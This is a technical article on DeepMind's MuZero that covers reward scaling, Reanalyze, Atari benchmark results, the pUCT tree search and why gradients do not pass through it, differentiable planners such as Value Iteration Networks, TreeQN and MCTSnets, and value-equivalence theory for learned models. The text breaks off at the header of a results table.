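A player can score at most 21 points in a game of Pong, while MuZero scored nearly a million in Seaquest. The gradient of a squared error is twice the error, so an error of 1,000 points would change the parameters 1,000 times as much as an error of one point. No single step size suits both scales. Wang describes how DQN dealt with this by clipping every reward to between −1 and 1. Clipping makes a 1,000-point bonus count the same as a 10-point one, so the best policy for the clipped rewards may do poorly in the real game.

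MuZero compresses rewards and values with a function that it can reverse:

φ(x) = sign(x)(√(|x| + 1) − 1) + 0.001x

For the target above, √10.91 is about 3.303, so φ(9.91) = 2.303 + 0.010, or about 2.31. A value of 10,000 becomes 109. The small last term keeps the function from flattening too much at large values.

MuZero next converts the number into weights on 601 categories, one for each whole number from −300 to 300, by splitting a total weight of 1 between the two nearest. The number 2.31 lies 31% of the way from 2 to 3, so category 2 gets 0.69 and category 3 gets 0.31, and the weighted average is still 2.31. The network has one output for each category, and the cross-entropy loss compares its predicted probabilities with these weights. If the network gives categories 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the loss is about 0.98, and it falls to 0.73 if they rise to 0.6 and 0.3. However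 bad the prediction, the gradient on each output (before the network converts them to probabilities) lies between −1 and 1. Schrittwieser and colleagues found this loss more stable than a squared error when rewards and values varied in scale.

When MuZero converts a prediction back into points, it averages the categories before it reverses φ, which matters when the outcome is uncertain. A reward that is 0 half the time and 100 the other half is worth 50 on average, but the average of φ(0) and φ(100) is 4.6, which converts back to about 30, so the compression undervalues gambles. Atari games contain little randomness, so the effect there is probably small.

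Board games don't need any of this because their results lie between −1 and 1, so a squared error can never exceed 4, and every game uses the same scale.

### Reanalyze

A stored search policy goes out of date because the network that guided the search may have been much weaker than the current one. The buffer still holds the observations, so MuZero can search the same position again, in a version that Schrittwieser and colleagues called *MuZero Reanalyze*. It encodes the old position with the current h, runs a new search and uses the new search policy as the target. The old actions and rewards stay the same because they record what happened.

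Reanalyze gives old data better targets as the network improves, whereas ordinary experience replay trains on old data repeatedly with the same targets. The new targets require extra searches. In the original version, 80% of updates used a fresh policy target. The value target used the value from a recent copy of the network instead of the stored ν. This copy stays fixed for a while so that the target does not shift with every update. DeepMind also drew each stored state for training 2.0 times on average, up from 0.1, reduced the number of steps of real rewards in the value target from ten to five, and cut the weight of the value loss to a quarter to avoid overfitting.

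Atari papers usually report a *human-normalised score*, which puts random play at 0% and a human tester at 100%:

score = 100% × (agent − random) / (human − random)

In Breakout, random play scores 1.72 points, the human tester scored 30.47 and MuZero scored 864, which gives MuZero a human-normalized score of 2,999%. With 200 million frames per game, about 39 days of continuous play, MuZero Reanalyze reached a median of 731% and a mean of 2,169% over the 57 games. The best earlier model-free agent with that much data, LASER, had a median of 431%. This comparison tests all of MuZero Reanalyze's changes together, so it does not show how much of the gain came from fresh targets.

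Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021) developed the method further in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, spelling it "Reanalyse". They point out that the policy target for a position comes from a search of that position, so it does not matter who played the game or how well. The quality of play affects the value target more, because that target includes rewards that an older, weaker policy collected. In their experience, the benefit of using real rewards outweighed the harm from using older data.

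They then varied the share of targets that came from old data while holding the total computation constant:

| Frames per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 127% | 451% |
| 200 million | 1,006% | 2,856% |
| 2 billion | 1,332% | 4,094% |

In the 20-million-frame runs, 99.5% of the targets came from reanalysed data. At 200 million frames, the median score was more than a third higher than the 731% reported in 2019. A further tenfold increase in data raised the median by only another third. In Ms. Pac-Man, the score rose by roughly the same amount each time the data grew by the same factor.

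At a share of 100%, the agent never plays and learns only from recordings of other players. The 2021 paper calls this *MuZero Unplugged*. Trained on recordings of DQN playing 46 Atari games, it reached a median score of 265%, compared with 156% for the best rival method, and at least equalled DQN's own score in 44 games. It did less well with little data. With 1% of the recordings, it lost at Pong by about 16 points on average, while CQL, a method that deliberately underestimates values, won by 19.

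Fresh training targets help only to the extent that the model used to compute them is accurate, and an agent that learns from recordings cannot find its model's errors by trying out actions. *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) argues that tree search is a poor choice in this setting if the data covers few situations or the environment is random. It proposes looking only one step ahead with the learned model instead. On the same Atari recordings, this method outperformed MuZero Unplugged by 43%, and it reached a benchmark score of 150% in one hour, compared with 17.8 hours for MuZero Unplugged.

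### The original results

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a separate MuZero for each game. With both programs running 800 simulations per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and was slightly stronger in Go. Replacing the rules with a learned model therefore did not weaken play in these games. This was the paper's most striking result, because small errors in a model should harm a long search in chess or Go.

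On Atari the program to beat was R2D2, a model-free agent also from DeepMind.

| Agent | Median | Mean | Frames per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 1,921% | 4,025% | 37.5 billion |
| MuZero | 2,041% | 4,999% | 20 billion |

MuZero scored higher than R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games and used about half as many frames, though its 20 billion frames still amount to more than ten years of play. Its median score was only 6% higher and its mean score 24% higher, but a few games dominate the mean. Time Pilot, Assault and Krull, where MuZero scored between 25,000% and 28,500%, together account for more than a quarter of it. Neither figure shows how badly MuZero did in its weakest games, where it sometimes scored nothing.

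### What has surpassed the Atari scores

Later agents first overtook MuZero in the number of games in which they beat the human benchmark. DeepMind (2020) presented Agent57, a model-free agent trained with an added reward for exploring, as the first to do so in all 57 games, compared with MuZero's 51. These included the hardest games, where MuZero and R2D2 scored far below the benchmark. Agent57's mean score of 4,766% and median of 1,933% were both slightly lower than MuZero's, and it needed about 80 billion frames to pass the human benchmark in every game.

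In *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues cut that to 390 million frames with a successor called MEME. They also compared agents at 200 million frames, taking MuZero's figures from the 2021 paper. Muesli, a 2021 DeepMind agent, borrows from MuZero.

| Agent at 200 million frames | Median | Mean | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 1,006% | 2,856% | 49 |
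| Muesli | 1,077% | 2,523% | 52 |
| MEME | 848% | 3,305% | 54 |

Each of the three is behind on some measure, so "best on Atari" depends on which one a paper chooses.

A later agent, LBC, has also beaten MuZero's mean of 4,999%. *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) introduced LBC, which learns which of many ways of behaving to use while it collects data. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a mean of 11,236% for it. A score of 100% is a modest standard, since the human players behind the baseline had two hours with each game, and the same source gives 123,000% for human world records. LBC also scored well below the human baseline in some games, reaching about 22% of the human score in Private Eye and 3% in Pitfall.

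More recently, in *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) replaced the hand-written loss function with a neural network, which they trained on the experience of many agents playing the 57 Atari games. They report that agents trained with this network match or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks, including games not used to train the network.

Small differences between these figures mean little, because papers test agents in different ways. The 2019 MuZero evaluation varied the start of each game by having the agent do nothing for up to 30 steps. Many later papers use "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent chose. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) uses sticky actions and reports final scores. It notes that some earlier work reported the best score reached during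 training, which can't be lower than the final score.

In mid-2025, MuZero's approach was still ahead when training data was very limited. The Atari 100k benchmark allows 400,000 frames per game, less than two hours of play, on 26 games. According to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), the best agent on it was EfficientZero V2, which is based on MuZero and still runs a Monte Carlo tree search before every action.

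## The tree search, and where the gradient stops

MuZero's search follows the same steps as AlphaZero's (selection, expansion, evaluation and backup), but it works on hidden states. A few formulas differ, mostly because Atari games give rewards during play and have no limit on the score.

### Selecting an action

For every action a at every node, the tree stores a visit count N, an average value Q, the policy prior P, and the reward and next hidden state that g predicted. A simulation starts at the root and at each node takes the action with the highest score:

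score(a) = Q̄(a) + P(a) · √M / (1 + N(a)) · [c₁ + log((M + c₂ + 1) / c₂)]

Here M is the total number of visits to the node's actions, and Q̄ is the average value rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The first term of this rule, called pUCT, favours actions that have done well so far. The second term gives a bonus to actions with a high prior, and an action's bonus shrinks as that action gets more visits.

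Schrittwieser and colleagues set c₁ to 1.25 and c₂ to 19,652. With these constants, the term in square brackets is 1.25 after 50 visits, 1.29 after 800, and 1.94 only after nearly 20,000. The logarithm therefore has little effect in searches of the size MuZero runs.

The rescaling matters much more. In a board game, values and priors both lie in a narrow range, so a program can simply add them. In Atari, the values might be 14 and 16 points in one game and 14,000 and 16,000 in another, and a bonus smaller than 1 would make no difference in the second. MuZero therefore uses the smallest and largest average values found anywhere in the current tree:

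Q̄(a) = (Q(a) − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min)

Dividing by the highest possible score would also have worked, but the programmers would have had to look that up for each game.

Suppose a node has two actions with priors of 0.7 and 0.3. The search has tried the first three times and the second once, and their average values are 14 and 16 points. If values in the tree run from 10 to 20, the rescaled values are 0.4 and 0.6. With M = 4, the scores are

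first action: 0.4 + 0.7 × 2/4 × 1.25 ≈ 0.84

second action: 0.6 + 0.3 × 2/2 × 1.25 ≈ 0.98

The simulation takes the second action. The visit counts become 3 and 2, and the visit shares move from 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.6 and 0.4.

### From a new node back to the root

While a simulation stays inside the tree, it only looks up stored rewards and hidden states. When it takes an action for the first time, MuZero calls g and f once each. A simulation that goes ten levels deep therefore needs no more network computation than one that goes two levels deep.

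The backup adds the predicted rewards along the path to the value of the new node. Say that the node in the example is the root, and that the simulation takes one more action after the second one and reaches a new node with a value of 20. The model predicts rewards of 0 and 2 for the two steps. With a discount of 0.9, the estimate for the second action is

0 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 20 = 18

(The formula printed in the MuZero paper starts one reward later, apparently because of an indexing error, so an action's value would leave out the reward for the action itself.) The average value of the second action rises from 16 to 17, or 0.7 after rescaling. On the next simulation, the first action scores 0.89 and the second 0.98, so the search takes the second action again.

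After 50 simulations in Atari, or 800 in a board game, MuZero converts the visit counts at the root into the search policy, using the same formula as AlphaZero. In Atari, it samples every move from this policy and lowers the temperature during training, from 1 to 0.5 halfway through and to 0.25 for the last quarter. If two actions received 60% and 40% of the visits, the first would have a probability of 0.6, 0.69 and 0.84 at these three temperatures.

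With unlimited simulations, this kind of search converges on the best policy in a one-player problem and on minimax play in a two-player game. For MuZero, that means the best policy under its learned model, which may differ from the real game.

### Why the visit counts have no useful gradient

Training a network through its search requires knowing how the search policy changes when a parameter changes slightly. In the example, suppose a small update raises the rescaled value of the second action from 0.60 to 0.61. Its score rises from about 0.98 to 0.99, but the search still selects it and the counts stay at 3 and 2. The counts are also the same if the value falls to 0.50. If it drops below about 0.46, the search selects the first action instead, and the counts jump to 4 and 1.

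The second action's visit share is a step function of that action's value, equal to 0.2 below a threshold and 0.4 above it. The slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. Backpropagation would therefore return a gradient of zero, even though a change in value large enough to cross the threshold would alter the policy.

More simulations make the steps smaller, but each step is still flat. More simulations also make the steps irregular, because a different choice early in the search adds a different node to the tree, which changes the averages above it and may change many later choices.

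Some parts of the search do respond smoothly. If the paths stay the same, raising the value of the new node by one point raises the average for the second action by 0.81/2, or about 0.4 points. A program could send a gradient back through these averages, but that gradient would not include the effect of the parameters on which paths the search takes.

| Part of MuZero | Effect of a tiny parameter change | Gradient in MuZero's training |
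|---|---|---|
| h, g and f, unrolled along the actions played | smooth | yes |
| Averages and rescaling in the tree, with the paths held fixed | smooth | none |
| Choice of an action at a node | usually none, occasionally a jump | none |
| Visit counts and search policy | usually none, occasionally a jump | none |

MuZero avoids the problem by using the results of the search as fixed targets. If the search policy is (0.6, 0.4) and the network's policy is (0.7, 0.3), the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the network's two logits is the network's policy minus the search policy, (0.1, −0.1). Gradient descent lowers the first logit and raises the second. This update does not depend on how the search arrived at 0.6 and 0.4. Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *AI planning in the imagination*, give this as the reason that MuZero does not need to differentiate through its search.

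### What the search approximates

The pUCT rule began as a hand-made heuristic. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that the visit counts it produces approximate the solution of a well-defined problem, which is to find the policy y that maximises

Σₐ y(a) q(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

The first part is the expected value of an action drawn from y, where q(a) is the search's value for action a. The second is a penalty for moving away from the policy prior P, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P, y) = Σₐ P(a) log(P(a)/y(a)). This divergence is zero when the two policies are equal and grows without limit as y(a) approaches zero for any action that P allows. The weight λ equals c√M/(A + M), where A is the number of actions and c is the constant in pUCT. Because λ shrinks roughly as 1/√M, a longer search relies more on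 its values and less on the prior. Many model-free methods update their policies by solving problems of this form, an approach called *regularised policy optimisation*.

The problem has an exact solution:

y(a) = λ P(a) / (α − q(a))

where α is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the two actions in the example, before the new visit, λ is 0.417 and α is 0.9, which gives probabilities of 0.58 and 0.42. Grill and colleagues compare this with visit shares that count one extra visit for each action, to avoid dividing by zero. These shares were 0.67 and 0.33 before the visit and are 0.57 and 0.43 after it, so a single simulation brought them close to the exact answer.

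*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) describes the solution as the policy at which all the pUCT scores are equal. In the example, both scores would be 0.9. The search had scores of 0.84 and 0.98, and it reduces such gaps by visiting the action with the higher score.

If the exact solution stayed constant during the search, each action's visit share would differ from it by at most (A − 1)/(A + M). For the 18 actions of an Atari game, this bound is 0.25 after 50 simulations and 0.74 after five. Because visit counts are whole numbers, they represent a policy only crudely when the search is short. The shares also change slowly, so a good move discovered late needs many more visits before its share reflects its value.

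The exact solution changes smoothly with the values. When the second action's value rises from 0.60 to 0.61, its probability rises from 0.417 to 0.423, while the visit counts stay the same. If MuZero used this formula, a gradient could pass through the last step of the search, from values to policy. The values would still depend on which paths the search had taken.

Grill and colleagues tested the formula in a scaled-down MuZero, using it to choose real actions, to choose actions inside the tree and to set the training target. On Ms. Pacman, the modified agent scored much higher than the original with five simulations per move. From about 24 simulations the scores were comparable, and at 50 the modified agent was only slightly better. When they tested the changes one at a time, most of the gain at five simulations came from the training target. At 50 simulations, most of it came from the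 choices inside the tree, where nodes far from the root still have few visits.

This result separates the tree's two functions, which are to estimate action values and to turn them into a better policy. A formula can do the second without visit counts. MPO, a model-free method, solves a closely related problem with values from an ordinary network, so this kind of policy improvement does not require a tree. The improved policy at the root still depends on how accurate the action values are.

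A small example from Frankston and Howard shows what the tree adds to those values. Going left from the root ends the game with a value of 1. Going right leads to a second choice, between −3 and 2. If the program averages those two values under a uniform prior, going right is worth −0.5 and the formula wrongly favours going left. If the program first applies the formula at the second choice, the −3 gets very little probability and the value of going right becomes about 1.98. At the root, the formula then assigns a probability of 98.4% to going right.

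Their algorithm, RMCTS, does this throughout the tree. It divides the simulations among actions in proportion to the prior, evaluates all positions at the same depth in one batch, and computes the exact policies from the bottom up. Because it does not shift its search towards moves that turn out well, it is a little weaker for the same number of simulations. In 64 games of Othello with 256 simulations each, it lost to the usual search by four discs on average. With 512 simulations it won by 7.2 discs, and took 0.18 seconds per game, compared with 2.3 for the usual search. Networks trained with it reached the same quality in about a third of the time.

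These tests all used exact rules, though Frankston and Howard point out that the method would also work with MuZero's model. Once RMCTS has allotted its simulations, the rest of its calculation is smooth, so a gradient could in principle pass through that part. Frankston and Howard instead use the results as training targets, as AlphaZero does.

### Planning by convolution

Other researchers have designed planners that a gradient can pass through from end to end. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, started from value iteration, a classic algorithm that works out the value of every situation at once. It begins with values of zero and repeats

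V(s) ← maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)]

where P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Take a corridor with a goal at its right-hand end, a reward of 1 for reaching it and a discount of 0.9. After one pass, the square next to the goal has a value of 1. After two passes the square before that has 0.9, and after three the next has 0.81. An agent that always moves to the neighbouring square with the higher value will reach the goal.

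On a map, each pass has the form of a layer in an image-processing network. Each action has its own 3×3 filter, and the one for "move right" multiplies the value of the right-hand neighbour by 0.9. The network then keeps the largest result for each square. A Value Iteration Network applies this layer a fixed number of times with the same filters. Another part of the network computes the rewards from the map. If the finished plan runs through a wall, the error propagates back through all the passes and lowers the reward at the wall.

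The max in this calculation is easier to differentiate than the selection step in MuZero's search. The larger of 0.84 and 0.98 is 0.98. If that number rises by 0.01, the max becomes 0.99, but the position of the larger number stays the same. Value iteration uses the max itself, which has a slope, while tree search uses the position to choose where to go next. Value iteration doesn't need to make that choice because it updates every square.

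Tamar and colleagues trained their network to copy shortest paths on random maps with obstacles. They then counted how often it reached the goal on new maps, and compared it with an ordinary convolutional network and a network adapted from image segmentation, neither of which had a planning part.

| Map size | Value Iteration Network | Convolutional | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
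| 16×16 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28×28 | 97.0% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

On the largest maps, the segmentation network made fewer mistakes on single moves than the Value Iteration Network (an error of 0.09 against 0.11) but completed far fewer routes, because the Value Iteration Network's mistakes were mostly in places where they did little harm. When the networks learned by trial and error instead of copying, the gap on 16×16 maps was wider, with the Value Iteration Network completing 82.5% of routes and the convolutional network 33.1%.

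The advantage comes partly from using the same filters in every pass, not only from depth. When Tamar and colleagues gave each pass its own filters, success on 16×16 maps fell from 99.3% to 95.6%. With a fifth of the training data, the same change lowered success from 98.2% to 91.9%. In another test, the network planned routes over photographs of Mars without any elevation data and succeeded 84.8% of the time. A planner using a separate obstacle detector, trained on the true elevations, reached 90.3%.

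The design is suited to maps but to little else. Information moves one square per pass, so a larger map needs more passes. The network also has to hold a value for every possible situation, which is feasible for a map of 784 squares but not for Go, which has far too many positions. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) also faults the network for allowing every action in every square. A wall cannot block a move in the plan, so the network has to represent it as a place with a low reward.

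### A small tree that is differentiable throughout

TreeQN, which Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017), in *TreeQN and ATreeC*, introduced, plans in hidden states as MuZero does. It encodes the screen, applies a learned transition function for every action, and repeats this to a fixed depth. The tree therefore contains every sequence of actions up to that depth, and there are no choices about where to search. To combine the values of the actions at a node, TreeQN uses a weighted average:

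b = Σ xᵢ · softmax(x)ᵢ

The softmax gives larger values more weight. For values of 0.4 and 0.6, the weights are 0.45 and 0.55, and their weighted average is 0.51. An ordinary maximum would give 0.6 and send the whole gradient down the better branch. The weighted average sends 60% of the gradient down the better branch and 40% down the other, so training improves the model along both. However, it also makes the node's value 0.09 lower than that of its best action.

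The network outputs a value for each action at the root, and the loss compares these values with the rewards the agent later received. The gradient passes back through the whole tree into the transition function, so the model learns to be accurate in the way this search requires. ATreeC uses the same tree but outputs a policy. Both outperformed similar agents without a tree on a box-pushing task and several Atari games, and deeper trees were often better.

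Farquhar and colleagues also tried adding losses to tie TreeQN's model more closely to the game. Training the predicted rewards to match the real ones helped, but training the predicted hidden states to match the encodings of later screens did not. They note that without such losses, TreeQN can equally be seen as a model-free network with an unusual architecture, since nothing forces its internal steps to represent real moves.

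A full search tree grows quickly. With 18 actions, it has 324 leaves at depth two and 5,832 at depth three. In Go, it has about 131,000 at depth two. MuZero can search much deeper with 800 simulations because it skips nearly all of these branches, and choosing which ones to skip is the step that has no gradient.

### MCTSnets: learning how to search

*Learning to Search with MCTSnets* (Guez, Weber and colleagues, 2018) kept the selective tree and made almost everything else learnable. An MCTSnet stores a vector of 128 numbers at each node instead of the counts and averages that MuZero stores. One network creates the vector for a new node, another updates a parent's vector from its child's during the backup, and a third maps the root's vector to the chosen action. A fourth network, the simulation policy, selects which branch to follow on the way down.

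For a given set of paths, all the updates to the vectors are differentiable, so backpropagation can train the first three networks. The choice of paths is still discrete, so Guez and colleagues train the simulation policy with REINFORCE, which makes random choices and then raises the probability of those that preceded a good result. A result is good here if the finished search gave the correct action a high probability.

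REINFORCE needs no gradient through the choices, but its estimates are noisy. A search of 25 simulations may involve hundreds of choices, and they all receive the same score at the end. Guez and colleagues reduced the noise by checking the network's answer after every simulation and crediting each choice only with the improvement that followed it. They also found that giving more weight to improvements that came soon after the choice helped, even though this no longer matches the true objective exactly.

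"Learning to Search with MCTSnets" tested the system on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. With 25 simulations per move, MCTSnet solved 84% of levels. Ordinary MCTS with a learned value network solved about 30% with the same number of simulations and needed about 20 times as many to match MCTSnet. A stronger version of ordinary MCTS, which also used a learned policy, solved about 65%.

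The comparison does not isolate the effect of sending gradients through the search. MCTSnet stores vectors that can hold much more information than a count and an average, and it performed reasonably even when it chose its paths at random. It also learned from the moves of a much longer search, with about 2,000 simulations per move. Guez and colleagues suggest that a learned search could compensate for the flaws of a learned model, but these experiments did not test this because MCTSnet had the exact rules of Sokoban.

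### Optimising the final score directly

A program can also improve its parameters without any gradient through the search. *Evolution strategies* add random noise to all the parameters, play an episode, subtract the same noise, play again, and compare the two scores. Averaged over many random directions, the differences show which way to move:

step ∝ Σᵢ [F(θ + σzᵢ) − F(θ − σzᵢ)] · zᵢ

Here F is the score of an episode, zᵢ is a random direction and σ is the size of the noise. The search does not have to be differentiable, because the method uses only the scores.

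The noise also smooths out the steps in the visit share. In the earlier example, an action's visit share is 0.4 when its value is above 0.46 and 0.2 when it is below. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 disturbs a value of 0.60, the value falls below the threshold about 8% of the time, and the average share is 0.383. At 0.61 the average is 0.386. The average therefore has a slope, which evolution strategies estimate by sampling.

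Martin and Sandholm (2024), in *AlphaZeroES*, used this method to ask whether AlphaZero's loss is the right one. They kept the network and the search but changed the objective. One version minimised the usual errors in policy and value, and the other maximised the score of the whole episode. The five tasks were collecting targets on a grid, Sokoban, finding a short tour of 20 cities, and two problems of selecting 20 of 40 points on a plane. Both versions trained for four hours, with a range of learning rates and ten runs for each setting. Maximising the score gave better results on all five tasks.

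On the city tour, the policy error fell about as far as it did in ordinary training. In Sokoban and the grid task, neither the policy error nor the value error fell noticeably, although the agent scored higher. This is good evidence that the value output can guide the search well even when, as was evidently the case in those two tasks, it forecasts the result poorly, at least in a search of only eight simulations.

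*AI planning in the imagination* had already applied the same method to a learned model, in an agent called PiZero. PiZero encodes the situation as a hidden state and runs MCTS with a learned dynamics function, much like MuZero. But its search uses four abstract actions with no fixed meaning, and another network converts the search's choice into a real action. No loss trains the model's rewards, values or steps to match those of the game. A single abstract action could stand for a long series of moves, such as walking to the far side of a map.

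With ten simulations per move and equal running time, PiZero outperformed AlphaZero on a ten-city tour, Sokoban and a coin-collecting task, although AlphaZero had the exact rules. The two agents differ in their actions and training method as well as their model, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the model.

### What MuZero may lose

MuZero trains its model on single sequences of actions that the agent played, but its search branches into many others. Farquhar and colleagues criticized Value Prediction Networks for this mismatch, since their model also learns from sequences without branches, and the criticism applies equally to MuZero. If g overrates an action that the agent has never taken in some kind of situation, no term in the loss corrects it. Further play partly corrects such errors, because the search visits an overrated action more often, the agent tries it, and the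 disappointing result enters the replay buffer.

The evidence that stopping the gradient at the search hurts MuZero's performance comes from small systems. TreeQN beat Value Prediction Networks on most of the Atari games that Farquhar and colleagues tried, as expected if training inside the tree helps, but the two systems also differ in other ways. AlphaZeroES is a cleaner test because only the objective changed. Its search came from Gumbel MuZero, a variant designed for very small search budgets, so coarse visit counts probably don't explain its advantage. But its networks had hidden layers of only 16 units, and because it used exact rules, it tests the training of the policy and value functions but not of a learned model.

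Neither alternative seems likely to work at MuZero's size. Evolution strategies have to find a good direction among all the parameters by trial and error, and Martin and Sandholm used batches of 10,000 episodes for their tiny networks. Sending a gradient through a search of 800 simulations would require storing or recomputing the intermediate results of 800 calls to g and f, whereas MuZero's training sends it through five calls to g. The gradient might not help much either, since *AlphaZeroES* cites work showing that gradients through long chaotic calculations can be useless.

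Keeping the search out of the gradient also has practical advantages. Reanalyze can refresh the targets, and the selection rule can change without changing the loss. TreeQN's model is sure to suit its planner only if the agent plans the same way it did in training. MuZero, by contrast, can train with 800 simulations per move and then play with many more, which makes it stronger in Go.

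## How accurate the learned model is

MuZero's search compares many action sequences that the agent has never played, so the quality of its choices depends on how well the dynamics function predicts their results. These predictions are hard to check against the real game because a hidden state need not resemble a board or a screen. Researchers have therefore judged the model mostly by the predicted rewards and values that the search uses.

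### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, defined what it means for a model to be correct in this sense. Their definition uses a one-step lookahead, the Bellman operator. Take a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each situation. The lookahead from situation s is

T_π v(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)]

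where r is the reward for an action drawn from π, s′ is the situation that follows, and E stands for the average over everything that might happen. Repeating the lookahead from any starting function eventually gives the value of the policy. A learned model has its own rewards and transitions, and therefore its own lookahead, T̃_π. The model is *value equivalent* to the environment, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions, if

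T̃_π v = T_π v

for every policy and every function in those sets.

Suppose an agent walks along a corridor of three squares towards a goal at the right-hand end, while a lamp on the wall goes on and off at alternate steps. Reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the game, and the discount is 0.9. If the agent always moves right, the three squares have values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, whether the lamp is on or off. A model that has the corridor right but never changes the lamp still gives the correct lookahead on these values. From the middle square, it is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in both the corridor and the model. But the model gives the wrong lookahead if v is instead a function that equals 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. From the middle square with the lamp off, the lookahead on that function is 0.9 in the corridor and 0 in the model.

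Each extra policy or function can only reduce the number of models that pass. For example, with 10 situations and 4 actions, the transition probabilities have 360 degrees of freedom. By Grimm and colleagues' formula, checking 10 independent functions under two sufficiently different policies leaves at most 200 of these open, and checking them under four such policies leaves none. A model then passes only if all its transition probabilities are correct, including those for the lamp.

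The definition is useful when the sets are small, because a network with limited capacity can leave out whatever the sets do not test. Grimm and colleagues also proved that the usual way of fitting a model, making the observed transitions as probable as possible, can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when the network can represent one.

### Proper value equivalence

A planner has no use for a function that pays for a lit lamp when the game does not. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, therefore kept only the functions that are the value of some policy. A model is *properly value equivalent* for a set of policies if

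ṽ_π = v_π

for every policy π in the set, where ṽ_π is the policy's value in the model and v_π its value in the environment. The model with the frozen lamp passes this test for every policy that ignores the lamp. It fails for a policy that moves only when the lamp is on, because an agent that starts in the dark would wait forever in the model but only one step in the real corridor.

If a model gives the right value for every deterministic policy, meaning one that always chooses the same action in the same situation, then the best policy in the model is also the best in the environment. Such a model can still be wrong about individual moves. For a maze of four rooms, Grimm and colleagues found a model with many diagonal moves that the real maze doesn't allow, but its errors cancelled out so that every policy had the right value.

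The guarantee requires the set to include every deterministic policy. If even one is left out, the model may evaluate it incorrectly, and that policy might be the only optimal one in the environment. MuZero's training covers far fewer policies than this.

### What a low loss guarantees

Grimm and colleagues showed how MuZero's loss relates to this definition. For a simplified version of the loss and the agent's own policy π, they derived

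C · E[loss] ≥ ‖v_π − T̃_πᴷ v_π‖²

The right-hand side measures the difference between the true values of π and the result of a K-step lookahead in the model that starts from those values. If this difference is zero, the model is properly value equivalent for π. The constant C does not depend on the model, so reducing the loss to zero would also reduce this difference to zero.

The derivation first shows that a low loss means the expected rewards and values are nearly right. This holds even though MuZero trains on single outcomes, which include luck, because the average of a squared error is never smaller than the square of the average error. The derivation then shows that the error of the whole lookahead is at most the sum of the errors in the rewards along the way, the value K steps ahead and the value at the start.

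The derivation relies on several simplifications and assumptions. Its loss omits the policy term and uses squared errors, whereas MuZero uses a cross-entropy over categories in Atari. It treats the search's value estimates as equal to the network's. It also assumes that the training data comes from the current policy and that the largest error in the value function is at most a fixed multiple of the typical error. Grimm and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation leaves out many details of the real algorithm.

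The bound is also loose. With the main Atari settings (K = 5, ten steps of real rewards and a discount of 0.997), their formula gives C a value of at least 4,700. For an average loss of 0.01, the bound on the lookahead error would then be about 7 or higher. The result helps explain what kind of model the loss is meant to produce, but it can't be used to certify that a trained model is accurate.

A bigger limitation is that the bound covers only the policy that collected the data, while search is supposed to find a better one. Grimm and colleagues tried to reduce this limitation by storing earlier versions of the policy with their value functions and training the model to predict those values too. On the 57 Atari games, this slightly improved the median score after 500 million frames.

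### Errors in trained models

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how far trained models fall short. They trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a moving cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play Breakout, and saved each network at several points during training. They chose deterministic tasks, in which a given sequence of actions from a given situation always earns the same rewards. For a sequence of h actions, they defined the error as

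| Σₖ γᵏrₖ − Σₖ γᵏr̂ₖ |

where r is the real reward, r̂ is the reward from unrolling g, and k runs from 0 to h − 1. The value network plays no part in this, so the error reflects only the model.

They first tested the model on the agent's own policy, which had produced the training data. The longest sequences had as many actions as the unrolls in training, ten for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five for Breakout. The errors were close to zero for one or two steps but grew steadily with the length of the sequence. The models were therefore not value equivalent even for this policy, for which value equivalence is most likely in theory.

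Next they ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four actions in the other two tasks, by how likely the agent was to play it. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the model's error. The pattern seemed to become clearer as training went on, possibly because the agents settled on fewer actions and stopped collecting data about the rest.

Most of the unlikely sequences are bad, so a search could tolerate some errors about them. He and colleagues therefore also used the model from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. If an early model does not assign a higher value to a better policy, searching it more deeply will not find that policy. The effect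 was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for the policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

### Searching without the policy prior

He and colleagues also tested how useful these models are for planning. To isolate the model's contribution, they removed the value network from the search and evaluated new nodes with random playouts, as Go programs did before AlphaGo. They ran these playouts inside the learned model for up to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout. They tested one version of the search with the policy prior and another with the same prior probability for every action, which had to rely on the model to find good actions.

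| Task | Learned model, equal priors | Learned model, policy prior |
|---|---|---|
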